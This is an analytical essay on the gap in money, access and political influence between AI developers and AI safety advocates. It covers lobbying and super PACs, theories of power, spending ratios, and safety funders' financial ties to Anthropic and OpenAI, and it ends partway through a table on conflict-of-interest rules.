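# The imbalance of money, access and influence between AI developers and AI safety advocates

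## Who are the two sides, and what would it mean for one to have more influence?

AI developers are the companies that build and sell the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They include Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Cloud and chip firms such as Microsoft and Nvidia supply much of their computing power, and investors pay for it. Safety advocates are the researchers, nonprofits, funders and campaigners who urge more caution, oversight or delay in AI development. They include the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that in 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who both signed that call. The two groups disagree about how fast AI should advance and what governments should require of the companies, and they have very different resources. Most of the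 evidence about the political side of this dispute comes from the United States.

Some developers and many of their investors also belong to a light-regulation camp, which favours fast deployment and few binding rules. The camp tries to influence elections mainly through Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates). Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the AI search company Perplexity, according to Gizmodo. According to *The AI Factions*, a guide to AI politics (Gage, 2026), this camp believes that AI will bring abundance, that regulation entrenches the leading companies and helps China, and that a single federal law should override state laws (known as preemption). The case against state laws is partly practical.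 KERA News (2026) quotes an advertisement that warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation." This complaint has some merit because a developer sells the same model in every state, but it supports making rules uniform, not making them less strict.

Anthropic is hard to place on one side. It builds frontier models, the most capable of their day, but its founders left OpenAI largely over safety, and it funds Public First, a network that campaigns for binding rules on AI. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) nonetheless places Anthropic beside OpenAI in "Big AI", a small group of companies, executives and investors who spend money to shape the rules that will govern them. Some safety advocates also do not consider the company one of their own. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI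 safety researcher, as saying Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community."

Individuals can also have ties to both sides. Many safety researchers work for developers, some in teams that work to keep AI systems acting as their makers intend. Gage lists OpenAI and Anthropic staff as backers of Dream NYC, a group allied with Public First, so OpenAI's president and some of its employees fund campaigns on opposite sides.

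Dividing the debate into two sides is therefore a simplification. Gage counts six factions, including left-wing populists who object less to the technology than to the people who control it, and right-wing populists who distrust large technology companies. Two sides are enough for comparing resources, as long as it is clear which side Anthropic is counted on. Counting its donations as safety money makes safety advocates look much richer, while counting them as industry money widens the developers' lead.

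### The argument in four steps

The concern about the imbalance rests on a short argument:

1. AI developers have far more resources than safety advocates.
2. Resources give influence over research, public debate and government.
3. Influence decides which risks get attention and action.
4. Risks that are costly for developers to address are therefore neglected.

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) describes a power asymmetry between the companies that profit from large language models (the systems behind chatbots) and other groups, such as civil society. It points to the growth of lobbying and warns that rules could come to serve the companies at everyone else's expense, an outcome known as regulatory capture.

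The relevant resources are money, computing power, skilled people, access and public attention. Money pays for lobbyists, campaigns and research grants. Computing power determines who can train the largest models, and often who can study them. Skilled people are scarce, and Anwar and colleagues note that regulators and public-interest bodies must somehow compete with the pay at leading AI companies. Access includes access to AI systems, whose inner workings and test results the developer sees first. It also includes access to the officials who make the rules.

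A group that holds one of these resources can often turn it into another. Academics who cannot afford the computing may look to industry for funds. Officials who know they lack expertise ask experts for help, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that most of those experts work for dominant technology companies with a stake in the answer. Public attention is the only one of these resources that a campaigner with little money can sometimes win, through a protest or a well-timed resignation.

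Each step can fail separately, so the sections below examine the evidence for each in turn. The gap in resources, for example, may be small or even reversed in a particular contest. Less than three weeks before the 2026 US midterm elections, Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the safety side's super PACs had become a major funding force while Leading the Future struggled to raise money.

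Money may also fail to buy influence. In June 2026 both camps spent heavily on a Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress, one to elect Alex Bores, who had sponsored an AI safety law in New York, and the other to defeat him. Bores lost, and Fortune (2026) reported that the winner, Micah Lasher, told both camps he would not take his cues from either. Leading the Future, which had opposed Bores, got the result it wanted despite spending less than its opponents, but one race is not enough to establish whether the spending mattered.

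Influence over officials does not necessarily determine which risks people worry about. Accidents, journalists and voters also put risks on the agenda, and developers publicise some of the gravest risks themselves. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned in its prospectus for investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity."

The conclusion follows only if developers use their influence to avoid dealing with the costly risks, a premise that usually goes unstated. They might not, because they also have a reason to want rules that bind everyone. Anwar and colleagues describe safe development as a collective action problem, in which most practitioners would prefer to be careful but competition pushes one company to cut corners and the others to follow. Even so, a company's request for regulation is weak evidence that the regulation will serve the public. *Law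 Proofing the Future* warns that lawmakers in a hurry to protect people from AI may expose them to regulatory capture instead.

### Three levels of influence

Political scientists have argued since the 1950s about how to tell who has power, and their answers lead to different ways of looking for it in AI policy. In 1957, Robert Dahl gave the simplest definition: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. To measure power in New Haven, Dahl went through political decisions one by one, noted who had proposed or vetoed what, and counted each participant's successes and defeats.

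The same method works for a contested AI bill. According to *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026), intense lobbying by web and AI companies led California's Democratic governor to veto a supposedly comprehensive AI bill. Dahl's tally would record a success for the companies. By his definition, however, they influenced the governor only if he would otherwise have signed the bill, and a veto that follows lobbying does not establish that.

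Bachrach and Baratz (1962), in *Two Faces of Power*, objected that researchers of Dahl's school saw only one of power's two faces, because counting decisions misses the questions that never come up for decision. People who benefit from existing arrangements can confine debate to issues that are safe for them, though much of this may result from established procedures and values without anyone planning it. This is power over the agenda, meaning which questions officials take up, as distinct from how they decide them. In later work, Bachrach and Baratz identified stages at which a demand for change can fail. Its supporters may never voice it, it may never reach the body that could act on it, or officials may gut it when they put it into practice.

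The fate of the call for a pause in AI development may be an example of developers having more influence than safety advocates. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyses six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Bengio and Russell, who had signed the call, both testified. The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, acknowledged that some experts wanted a pause and then said, "I don't think it's going to happen." Leach attributes this to a belief that AI's advance is inevitable, which industry witnesses promoted throughout the hearings.

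Bachrach and Baratz held that an observer must find a real grievance, open or hidden, before claiming that someone has kept it off the agenda. This case meets that test because the grievance was expressed in a public letter. It is less clear that industry kept it off the agenda, because Blumenthal may simply have made a sound forecast about Congress.

Lukes (2005), in *Power*, whose central chapter dates from 1974, argued that both earlier views still covered power only where there was conflict. Lukes held that the most effective use of power prevents conflict by shaping what people want, so that they have no grievance to voice. The interests of the powerful may still conflict with the "real interests" of everyone else, but the conflict stays latent because the people who lose out do not see it.

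A 2026 publicity campaign shows what an attempt at this might look like. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* relays a WIRED investigation into Build American AI, a nonprofit that Leading the Future runs. The nonprofit was reportedly paying social media influencers to promote American AI and warn about China's. According to Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a staff member at the marketing agency in charge said the aim was to subtly shift public debate. A viewer who concludes that any slowdown means defeat by China will see little reason to ask for stricter rules, even though nobody has ordered or outvoted them. The reports describe the campaign's aims but not its effects, so it is unclear whether many viewers drew that conclusion.

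Influence over what people want is also the hardest kind to prove. Nelson Polsby, an ally of Dahl's, complained that an analyst who assigns "real" interests to people can dismiss anyone who disagrees as deluded, so no evidence could refute the theory. Lukes answered that claims about real interests rest on hypotheses that evidence can support or refute. In a later preface to the book, he accepts that evidence of this kind of influence is especially hard to find, and that looking for it can lead to unsupported accusations and even conspiracy theories.

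The Senate hearings that Leach studied illustrate the difficulty. Leach argues that senators adopted the industry's view of AI, and cites a shared metaphor as one example. Nvidia's chief scientist said that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker said much the same. But Booker said it at the first hearing, and the Nvidia scientist did not speak until the third. The most extravagant estimate of AI's economic value that Leach quotes came from Russell, who had asked for the pause. An idea that suits an industry may have reached a senator in some other way, or the senator may simply have found it convincing. Lukes could not decide whether rational persuasion counts as power, because a person who accepts a good reason does so freely. The same doubt applies to safety advocates, who also try to change what the public wants.

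### Catastrophic risk and present harms

Safety advocates disagree about which risks deserve attention. Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes very large-scale harm, up to human extinction, for instance because people lose control of a powerful system or someone uses one to build a weapon. Present harms are those that AI already causes or that critics accuse it of causing, such as discrimination, fraud, job loss and damage to children. The two call for different kinds of evidence. Someone robbed by an automated scam can testify or sue, while the case for catastrophic risk rests on forecasts, experiments and expert judgement. People who make that case argue that waiting for victims would mean acting too late.

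The quarrel became public over the 2023 pause letter. *Views on AI Aren't Binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas) recounts that some of the most deeply felt criticism came from researchers who were also working to reduce AI's dangers to society. They thought the letter gave too much attention to speculative risks and disregarded harms the industry was already causing. People often call the critics' community "AI ethics" and the letter's supporters "AI safety". Both groups count as safety advocates here because both urge more caution or oversight.

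They compete because legislative time is limited, as are the resources of funders and newspapers. *Brainrot* (2026) likens choosing among AI risks to triage, in which someone must decide what to treat and in what order while industry, think tanks, nonprofits and academics all press their own concerns. Suspicion adds to the rivalry. Bristow and colleagues observe that companies can exploit talk of powerful, uncontrollable AI for financial gain, whether or not the talk is true. A critic who believes this is happening will treat a warning of extinction as advertising.

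Bristow and colleagues nevertheless consider the division partly false. They find shared ground and goodwill between the communities, and a wider range of opinion than the two labels suggest. Some measures would serve both causes. For example, a rule that lets outsiders test a model before its release could reveal both a tendency to discriminate and an ability to help build weapons.

The four-step argument implies that the more a remedy costs the developer, the more likely it is to be neglected, whichever cause it serves. Halting training, which addresses catastrophic risk, would cost more than almost any other measure. But a company can publish a document about catastrophic risk cheaply, while it may lose users and revenue if it redesigns a popular chatbot to protect children. If developers' resources do shape the agenda, we should see signs of it around the expensive remedies for either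 kind of risk.

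## How large is the gap in money and people?

AI developers outspend safety advocates on every available measure, so the first step of the argument holds. For 2025, the ratio ranges from about 12 to 1 to about 800 to 1, depending on what counts as developer spending and safety spending.

### What developers spend

The largest figures are for capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and chips. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet together spent $410 billion in 2025, according to a Financial Times tally in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026). *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports 2026 plans of $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta, for a total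 of up to about $740 billion. SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI, plans to spend up to $88 billion more.

Estimates of 2025 spending differ. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) gives a Bloomberg total of $359 billion for the same four companies, an eighth lower. Planned spending for 2026 rose from about $650 billion in February to $725 billion after the first-quarter results and $740 billion by the end of October. Some of that growth pays for higher prices rather than extra computing power. Tom's Hardware notes that Microsoft's finance chief attributed $25 billion of the company's budget to the rising cost of memory chips.

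Not all of this money goes to AI. Amazon also builds warehouses, for example. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2025) reports that Amazon's cloud unit accounted for less than half of the company's capital expenditure in the second quarter of 2025 and 78.5% in the third. Cloud data centres also run ordinary websites and business software as well as AI models.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power, so their accounts give a different view of what it costs to develop AI. Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public*, reports that OpenAI took in $13.07 billion in 2025 and had costs of $34 billion, including $19.18 billion for research and development and $5.73 billion for sales and marketing. Research and development spending was $7.81 billion a year earlier, according to TechSpot, so it rose to about two and a half times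 that amount.

Anthropic has grown faster from a smaller base. Its revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025, according to its prospectus (IANS, *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue*, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it had revenue of $17 billion and operating expenses of $17.5 billion (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). It has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure.

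### What safety funders give

Most of the philanthropic money for AI safety comes from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. The table lists the main funders and how much each gave or expects to give, in millions of dollars.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 | Its own forecast |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 | First-half total, doubled |
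| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Estimate |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 | Plan in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 | Midpoint of a $20–40 million plan |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Estimate |
| Five smaller funders | 19 | 30 | Estimates for three of the five |
| **Total** | **554** | **1,780** | |

Many of these numbers are best guesses from public information. Some money is also counted twice, because funders give to one another. Coefficient Giving, for instance, supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that has begun to make its own grants. The overlaps are probably too small to change the totals much.

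The table's most important entry is Coefficient Giving's $400 million, the sum of published grants in two of its funds. The organisation's own *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The two funds may cover a wider range of work than this. Using the $351 million figure lowers the 2025 total to about $505 million.

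The forecast of $1 billion for 2026 has a primary source in Coefficient Giving, which says it is on track to commit more than that. Spending in 2026 will be lower than $1 billion because the amount committed includes grants that recipients will spend over several years. Examples are more than $70 million over two years for the research group Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress.

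Plans can also change quickly. In March, Coefficient Giving warned in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that its AI giving might not increase dramatically during the year. But in August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is a much less certain figure. Taylor, who chairs the foundation's board, writes in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expects to invest at least $1 billion over a year in four areas, including "AI resilience". That area covers children's wellbeing and defence against biological threats as well as the safety of AI models, and Taylor gives no breakdown. If the foundation splits the money evenly, $250 million is right for AI resilience as a whole but too high for model safety.

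The table also leaves out most of the money behind consumer, civil-rights and child-protection groups that campaign on present harms, because the funders it lists concentrate on catastrophic risk. It omits university salaries and campaign donations too. A full count of safety advocates' resources would be higher, but nobody seems to have made one.

Governments add a smaller amount. Publicly recorded funding in recent years includes about $159 million for the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, and $74 million for safety work at ARIA, a British research agency. Canada has put in $36.5 million, the US National Science Foundation $20 million and Australia $19.7 million. The US counterpart of the British institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), started with up to $10 million that Congress set aside in 2024. The five larger sums come to about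 $309 million over several years, less than Coefficient Giving committed in August 2026.

### What the ratio measures

In 2025, the four companies' capital expenditure was $410 billion, roughly 740 times the $0.55 billion in philanthropic giving. In 2026, it is about $740 billion, roughly 420 times the $1.78 billion in giving. The ratio fell by almost half because giving more than tripled while capital expenditure rose by 80%, but the difference in dollars grew by nearly $330 billion.

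Both trends matter. A research group that can now afford a second team is better off regardless of how much Amazon spends on chips, but a developer's extra billions weaken the group's position when the two compete for scarce researchers.

The table below shows how much the result for 2025 depends on the choice of figures.

| Comparison for 2025 | Calculation ($ billion) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure, with Coefficient Giving's own total | 410 ÷ 0.505 | 810 to 1 |
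| Capital expenditure, main estimate | 410 ÷ 0.554 | 740 to 1 |
| Capital expenditure, Bloomberg's count | 359 ÷ 0.554 | 650 to 1 |
| All recorded government funding added to 2025 | 410 ÷ 0.863 | 475 to 1 |
| One year's wear on the assets bought in 2025 | 82 ÷ 0.554 | 150 to 1 |
| OpenAI's research and development only | 19.18 ÷ 0.554 | 35 to 1 |
| The same, if 5% of it were safety work | 18.22 ÷ 1.513 | 12 to 1 |

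The $82 billion figure adjusts for the fact that a data centre lasts for years while a grant mostly pays for salaries. IEEE ComSoc (2025), an engineering society's technology blog, cites an estimate that AI assets lose about 20% of their value each year, and 20% of $410 billion is $82 billion. This figure still understates the developers' annual costs, because it leaves out equipment they bought in earlier years and the electricity to run all of it.

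Leaving out data centres gives a better comparison of research spending. OpenAI alone spent 35 times as much on research and development as all the listed funders gave to AI safety. Its sales and marketing budget was ten times their total. Including other developers' research would widen the gap, but comparable figures are scarce. Google's research budget, for example, covers much besides AI. OpenAI's research costs probably include a large bill for rented computing, so this comparison still includes some data centre costs.

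The last row of the table covers the biggest unknown, how much companies themselves spend on safety. Neither OpenAI's reported research total nor the operating expenses Nolan gives for Anthropic separate safety from other work. If OpenAI devoted 5% of its research budget to safety, a purely illustrative figure, it would be spending $960 million, far more than all the outside funders gave. Moving that amount to the safety side of the comparison would cut the ratio from 35 to 1 to about 12 to 1.

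People disagree about whether AI developers' in-house work belongs on the safety side of the comparison, and the answer also depends on how companies classify their spending. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, grew out of safety research and is now a standard way to make chatbots useful. A company could reasonably classify the same experiment as safety or as product development, so a published safety budget would mean little without a definition of what it included.

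A much larger ratio that often comes up in this debate, 10,000 to 1, no longer fits the figures. At that ratio, capital expenditure of $410 billion in 2025 would imply $41 million for safety, but the technical grants in Coefficient Giving's letter came to $157 million that year and had reached $46 million in 2024. The claim overstates the gap by a factor of about 13 for 2025 and 24 for 2026.

How much funding safety needs depends on how hard the safety problems are and whether more money would help solve them, so even an accurate ratio does not establish that safety is underfunded. Building inspectors, for example, do not need the same budgets as builders, because inspecting a building costs far less than putting it up. Capital expenditure indicates how much a company stands to lose from a rule that delays or restricts what it can sell, but it does not translate directly into political influence,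 because money already spent on a data centre cannot be spent on lobbyists.

### How many people work on AI safety?

Counts of people are even rougher than the financial estimates. In a 2025 analysis of the field's growth, the researcher Stephen McAleese listed organisations that work on AI safety and added up their estimated staff, reaching about 600 full-time equivalents in technical research and 500 in other work, such as policy. This method tends to miss academics who spend part of their time on the subject, and it requires a judgement about which teams inside a large company qualify. The Counterfactual, a blog about AI safety strategy, gives a figure of "a few thousand people working on AI risk" without explaining the estimate. Both figures may be fair for different definitions and dates, but neither is precise enough to calculate a meaningful ratio to a company's headcount.

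Many people want to work in AI safety. MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers, began with five fellows and now runs several cohorts a year of around 100. It accepts 4–7% of applicants, according to Coefficient Giving. MATS reports that more than 80% of its former fellows work full-time in AI safety and security. Some of them work for AI developers, so the programme supplies safety researchers to the developers as well as to organisations outside them.

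Experienced people are scarcer, and developers can pay more for them. The Counterfactual estimates that most senior machine-learning researchers who work on making models more capable earn between $500,000 and $1 million a year. At $1 million each, the $1.78 billion that funders expect to give in 2026 would pay for fewer than 1,800 such researchers, with nothing left for computing, offices or other staff.

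AI companies also compete for people who work on safety. Some candidates for grantmaking jobs at Coefficient Giving could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at a large AI company, and the organisation does not intend to match that pay. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said that government safety institutes had also found it hard to keep their staff. A shortage of experienced staff at these institutes is more serious than their small budgets suggest, because the institutes are supposed to check developers' claims.

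### The demand for a third of research budgets

In 2024 Bengio, Russell, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and others called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. Their widely cited proposal, made in the *Science* paper *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, would change the balance inside the companies.

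Spending a third of research budgets on safety would mean one dollar of safety research for every two dollars of other research. The demand doesn't cover spending on data centres, but meeting it would still be a very large shift. A third of OpenAI's research budget in 2025 was $6.4 billion, more than eleven times what all the outside funders gave.

Nothing suggests that developers have adopted the proposal. OpenAI had made a smaller promise in July 2023, when it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI systems far more capable than people. It disbanded the team in May 2024, the month the Science article appeared. Its research budget has since grown sharply, but outsiders have no separate figure for safety, so they cannot tell whether safety's share rose or fell.

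A fixed share would give companies a reason to relabel existing work as safety work. The proposal's breadth makes this easier. Reducing a chatbot's factual errors, for instance, makes it both safer to use and easier to sell. An auditor could limit the relabelling, but only with access to the company's projects and a definition of safety that both sides accepted. A fixed share that bound every developer would, however, ease the collective action problem that Anwar and colleagues describe.

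### How quickly could the field spend more?

Money may not be the main constraint on safety research outside the companies. The Counterfactual argues that the research cannot absorb billions of dollars, because the field is too small and has only 30 to 60 grantmakers. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team distributed about $140 million in a year with three investigators, or nearly $47 million each. Grantmakers have to read proposals, check applicants and sometimes persuade a researcher to start an organisation.

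Recent growth counts against the strongest version of this objection. Coefficient Giving more than tripled its technical grants in 2025, spreading them over more than 200 awards, and concluded that the bottleneck was now the supply of funding and talent rather than a lack of useful research directions. It has since approved its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It also approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to start an institute, twelve days after first speaking with him. Research groups can also spend money on more computing power without first finding more staff.

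These examples show that funders can move money faster. Most of the largest grants are only months old, so it is too early to tell whether the research will be good. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main obstacle to doing more, and it expects to keep turning down good proposals.

The objection is weaker against the demand for a third of company budgets. Developers already employ skilled researchers and control the computing power they need, so a company could move both between projects without waiting for the outside field to grow. Doing so would slow its other research, which helps explain why companies have not volunteered.

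The Counterfactual recommends that outside donors put billions into media, campaigns and political organisations, since those industries already have experience spending such sums. But their ability to spend the money does not guarantee that they will persuade people. The same essay describes a well-reviewed documentary on AI risk that took only $713,480 at the US box office, or about 64,000 tickets.

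Share sales at Anthropic and OpenAI could soon lead to around $40 billion a year in new giving across all causes, according to an estimate that Berger discussed with Smith. If a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field would have $4 billion a year to distribute. Sixty grantmakers would each have to distribute about $67 million a year, over 40% more than each of Coefficient Giving's three investigators managed.

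## Who pays the safety advocates, and does it make them dependent?

Three funders with financial links to OpenAI or Anthropic supplied about 79% of philanthropic money for AI safety in 2025 and expect to supply about 72% in 2026. They are Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the OpenAI Foundation. Anthropic's founders and staff could soon add far more. Because of these links, some safety groups may have more to spend when the firms they scrutinise do well, though the links are not evidence that anyone has softened a finding or refused a grant to protect a company.

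### Where the money comes from

Coefficient Giving grew out of the philanthropy of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that it has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to causes including AI safety, global health and animal welfare. Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's earliest investors and attended its board meetings without a vote. In early 2025 the couple moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally from selling them. Their spokesman would not name the nonprofit, according to a New York Times report excerpted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026).

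The name would show whether safety grants depend on Anthropic's share price. Bass (2026), a hostile critic of the company, claimed in a social media post that the shares are held by Good Ventures, the couple's foundation and Coefficient's original funder, and are worth more than $7.7 billion, up from $500 million about sixteen months earlier. The couple have not confirmed this. If it is true, a fall in Anthropic's share price would leave Coefficient with less to give.

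Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, also invested early in Anthropic. He says he invests in AI as a policy and spends the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that refusing to invest would change little because well-known AI founders can easily raise money elsewhere, while the returns pay for safety work that is most needed if AI advances quickly.

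One objection to investing in an AI developer is that it signals approval and may make the investor slower to criticise. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic partly to avoid becoming biased in its favour. Tallinn has said that the appearance of approval was a reason to hesitate.

The OpenAI Foundation has the closest tie to a developer. Its wealth is mostly its stake in OpenAI, which was about 26% when the company restructured in October 2025. Taylor describes a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and to the AI resilience programme, which will pay for independent testing of AI models. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, heads the programme and will therefore help choose which outside testers receive money that comes from OpenAI shares.

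### Anthropic's flotation and its giving pledges

Anthropic went public in November 2026. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, which raised a record $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The company, its staff and its founders have each promised some of their shares to good causes. The table values those promises at the offer price.

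| Source of shares | Approximate value | Who chooses the recipients | When money could move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Anthropic | No timetable yet |
| Staff pledges and the company's matching gifts | $66 billion | Mainly staff | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Co-founders' pledge | $112 billion | The seven co-founders | Some from spring 2027, the rest by late 2027 |

The Public Benefit Fund holds 5% of Anthropic's shares. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. Anthropic also promises not to use the fund's Anthropic shares for lobbying or political donations. Its examples of possible spending are large gifts to traditional nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people, so the fund may give little or nothing to AI safety. Because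 Anthropic owns the fund outright, a safety group that accepted a grant from it would in effect be taking the company's money.

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation programme. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by a longer-serving employee, and one for each pledged by a newer employee. Canelakes reports that most holders cannot sell their shares for up to 180 days, though the ban could end earlier, after the first-quarter results for 2027. Charities may wait longer because some staff use donor-advised funds, which let donors set money aside for charity and recommend the recipients later. The law sets no minimum annual payout for these funds.

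The founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity is the largest of these promises and the least certain. Anthropic's share filing calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so they are not legally binding. Neither the recipients nor the timing is settled. The value also changes with the share price. A month before the flotation, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) used the latest private price to estimate a value almost a third lower than $112 billion.

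The founders could keep the pledge by donating shares without losing their say in the company. Sataua explains that the seven together control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a special share. Each founder keeps a part in deciding how those votes are cast as long as they hold at least 2% of the ordinary shares they had when the company went public. A separate trust limits the founders' control because it can appoint a majority of the board.

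### How a donor can influence a safety group

A donor can steer the field by refusing money to groups whose work threatens the donor's interests. A group can also drop a criticism because it fears losing a grant. Or the donor and the group may think alike because they trained, worked and socialised together, so they agree without any instruction or self-censorship.

These possibilities call for different remedies. Having more independent donors would make it harder for any one of them to steer advocates. Banning gifts from AI companies' staff would remove one reason for advocates to censor themselves. Neither would do much about a shared outlook, since new donors and grantees may come from the same circle.

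### The PauseAI complaint

Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, has made the most direct accusation of steering. In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, an appeal to members of an online forum, she wrote that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) would not fund the group "for political reasons". In a later post, *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she accused the funder of giving nonsensical reasons in 2023 for not exploring a pause, and of doing so "because they serve Anthropic's interests."

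The complaint is worth taking seriously because Moskovitz and Tuna still held their Anthropic shares personally in 2023, which gave them a conflict of interest, and because cost is unlikely to explain the refusal. PauseAI US projected an annual budget of $440,000, and Coefficient committed 800 times that amount in August 2026 alone.

But Elmore offers no document or witness to prove the motive. One forum user replied that people disagree about how well a pause movement would work, how much safety research is possible inside the companies, and how likely a catastrophe is. A funder with no shares in Anthropic could have refused for any of those reasons.

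Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* repeats Elmore's accusation. It quotes Coefficient on its work with a growing number of donors but includes no direct answer to the accusation. Moskovitz's recent comments do not fit the accusation well. At the time of the flotation, he told the New York Times that he had invested in Anthropic to promote safety, and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. But he said this three years after the disputed decision, and his comments do not show how Coefficient's staff reached it.

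Elmore says PauseAI US has received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. Tallinn, an early Anthropic investor, is the fund's main donor and a co-founder of the institute. He has therefore helped pay for a campaign to stop the kind of work Anthropic does, which suggests that AI wealth sometimes reaches the industry's harshest critics.

### When one funder dominates

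Coefficient supplied about 72% of the listed safety giving in 2025, so even an honest mistake by a few of its staff could leave a whole line of work without money. In an October 2025 post that Transformer quotes, Coefficient acknowledged that it held "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and asked other donors to correct its blind spots.

Some recipients depend on Coefficient even more than the field as a whole does. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more to the research group, and Coefficient's grants add up to $47.8 million, about 96% of the listed total. Epoch also receives smaller gifts and earns money from contracts, but it would still have to shrink drastically if Coefficient withdrew.

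Coefficient's share of the field's funding should fall to about 56% in 2026 as other funders expand. Donations from Anthropic's staff could reduce it further, but only if the staff choose the recipients themselves. Coefficient invites outside donors to give through its funds if they can contribute more than $250,000 a year, and busy employees may be glad to let its experts decide where the money goes. Pollard reports that Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, said in July that he did not expect the organization to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role".

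### Self-censorship and shared circles

Holden Karnofsky's career shows how closely the funders are connected to one developer. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic, and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He led work on Anthropic's revised safety policy, which recommends that developers have independent bodies review their safety claims. Transformer quotes him as saying that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the kinds of nonprofits that might do these reviews.

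A reviewer in that position could soften its wording without being threatened, simply because it hoped for more donations. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, because criticism deleted from a draft leaves no public trace. There is at least one small counterexample. Transformer printed Elmore's accusation against Coefficient, its main funder, and disclosed the funding.

There is better evidence that safety advocates and AI developers share social circles, though not of what effect this has. Many people in AI safety belong to or came from effective altruism, a movement that urges people to give where each dollar does the most good. Transformer reported that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for one of the movement's conferences in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence team combined.

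METR, a nonprofit that assesses whether developers could lose control of their most advanced models, discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), who quotes this disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that many METR staff would fail the independence rules for financial auditors, who generally cannot audit people they have lived with or dated.

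Auditors' independence is a fair standard for AI evaluators to aim for, but it is harder to meet in a field this small, where many of the people able to assess a frontier model have worked with the people who build them. Auditors also have a large profession to draw on and laws that define independence, both of which AI evaluators so far lack.

### What the conflict-of-interest rules cover

Safety groups and the organisations that report on AI have very different rules about money from developers.

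| Organisation | Money from AI companies | Donations from their employees | Other ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Refuses it | Refuses them from frontier developers' staff | Uses companies' models free of charge |
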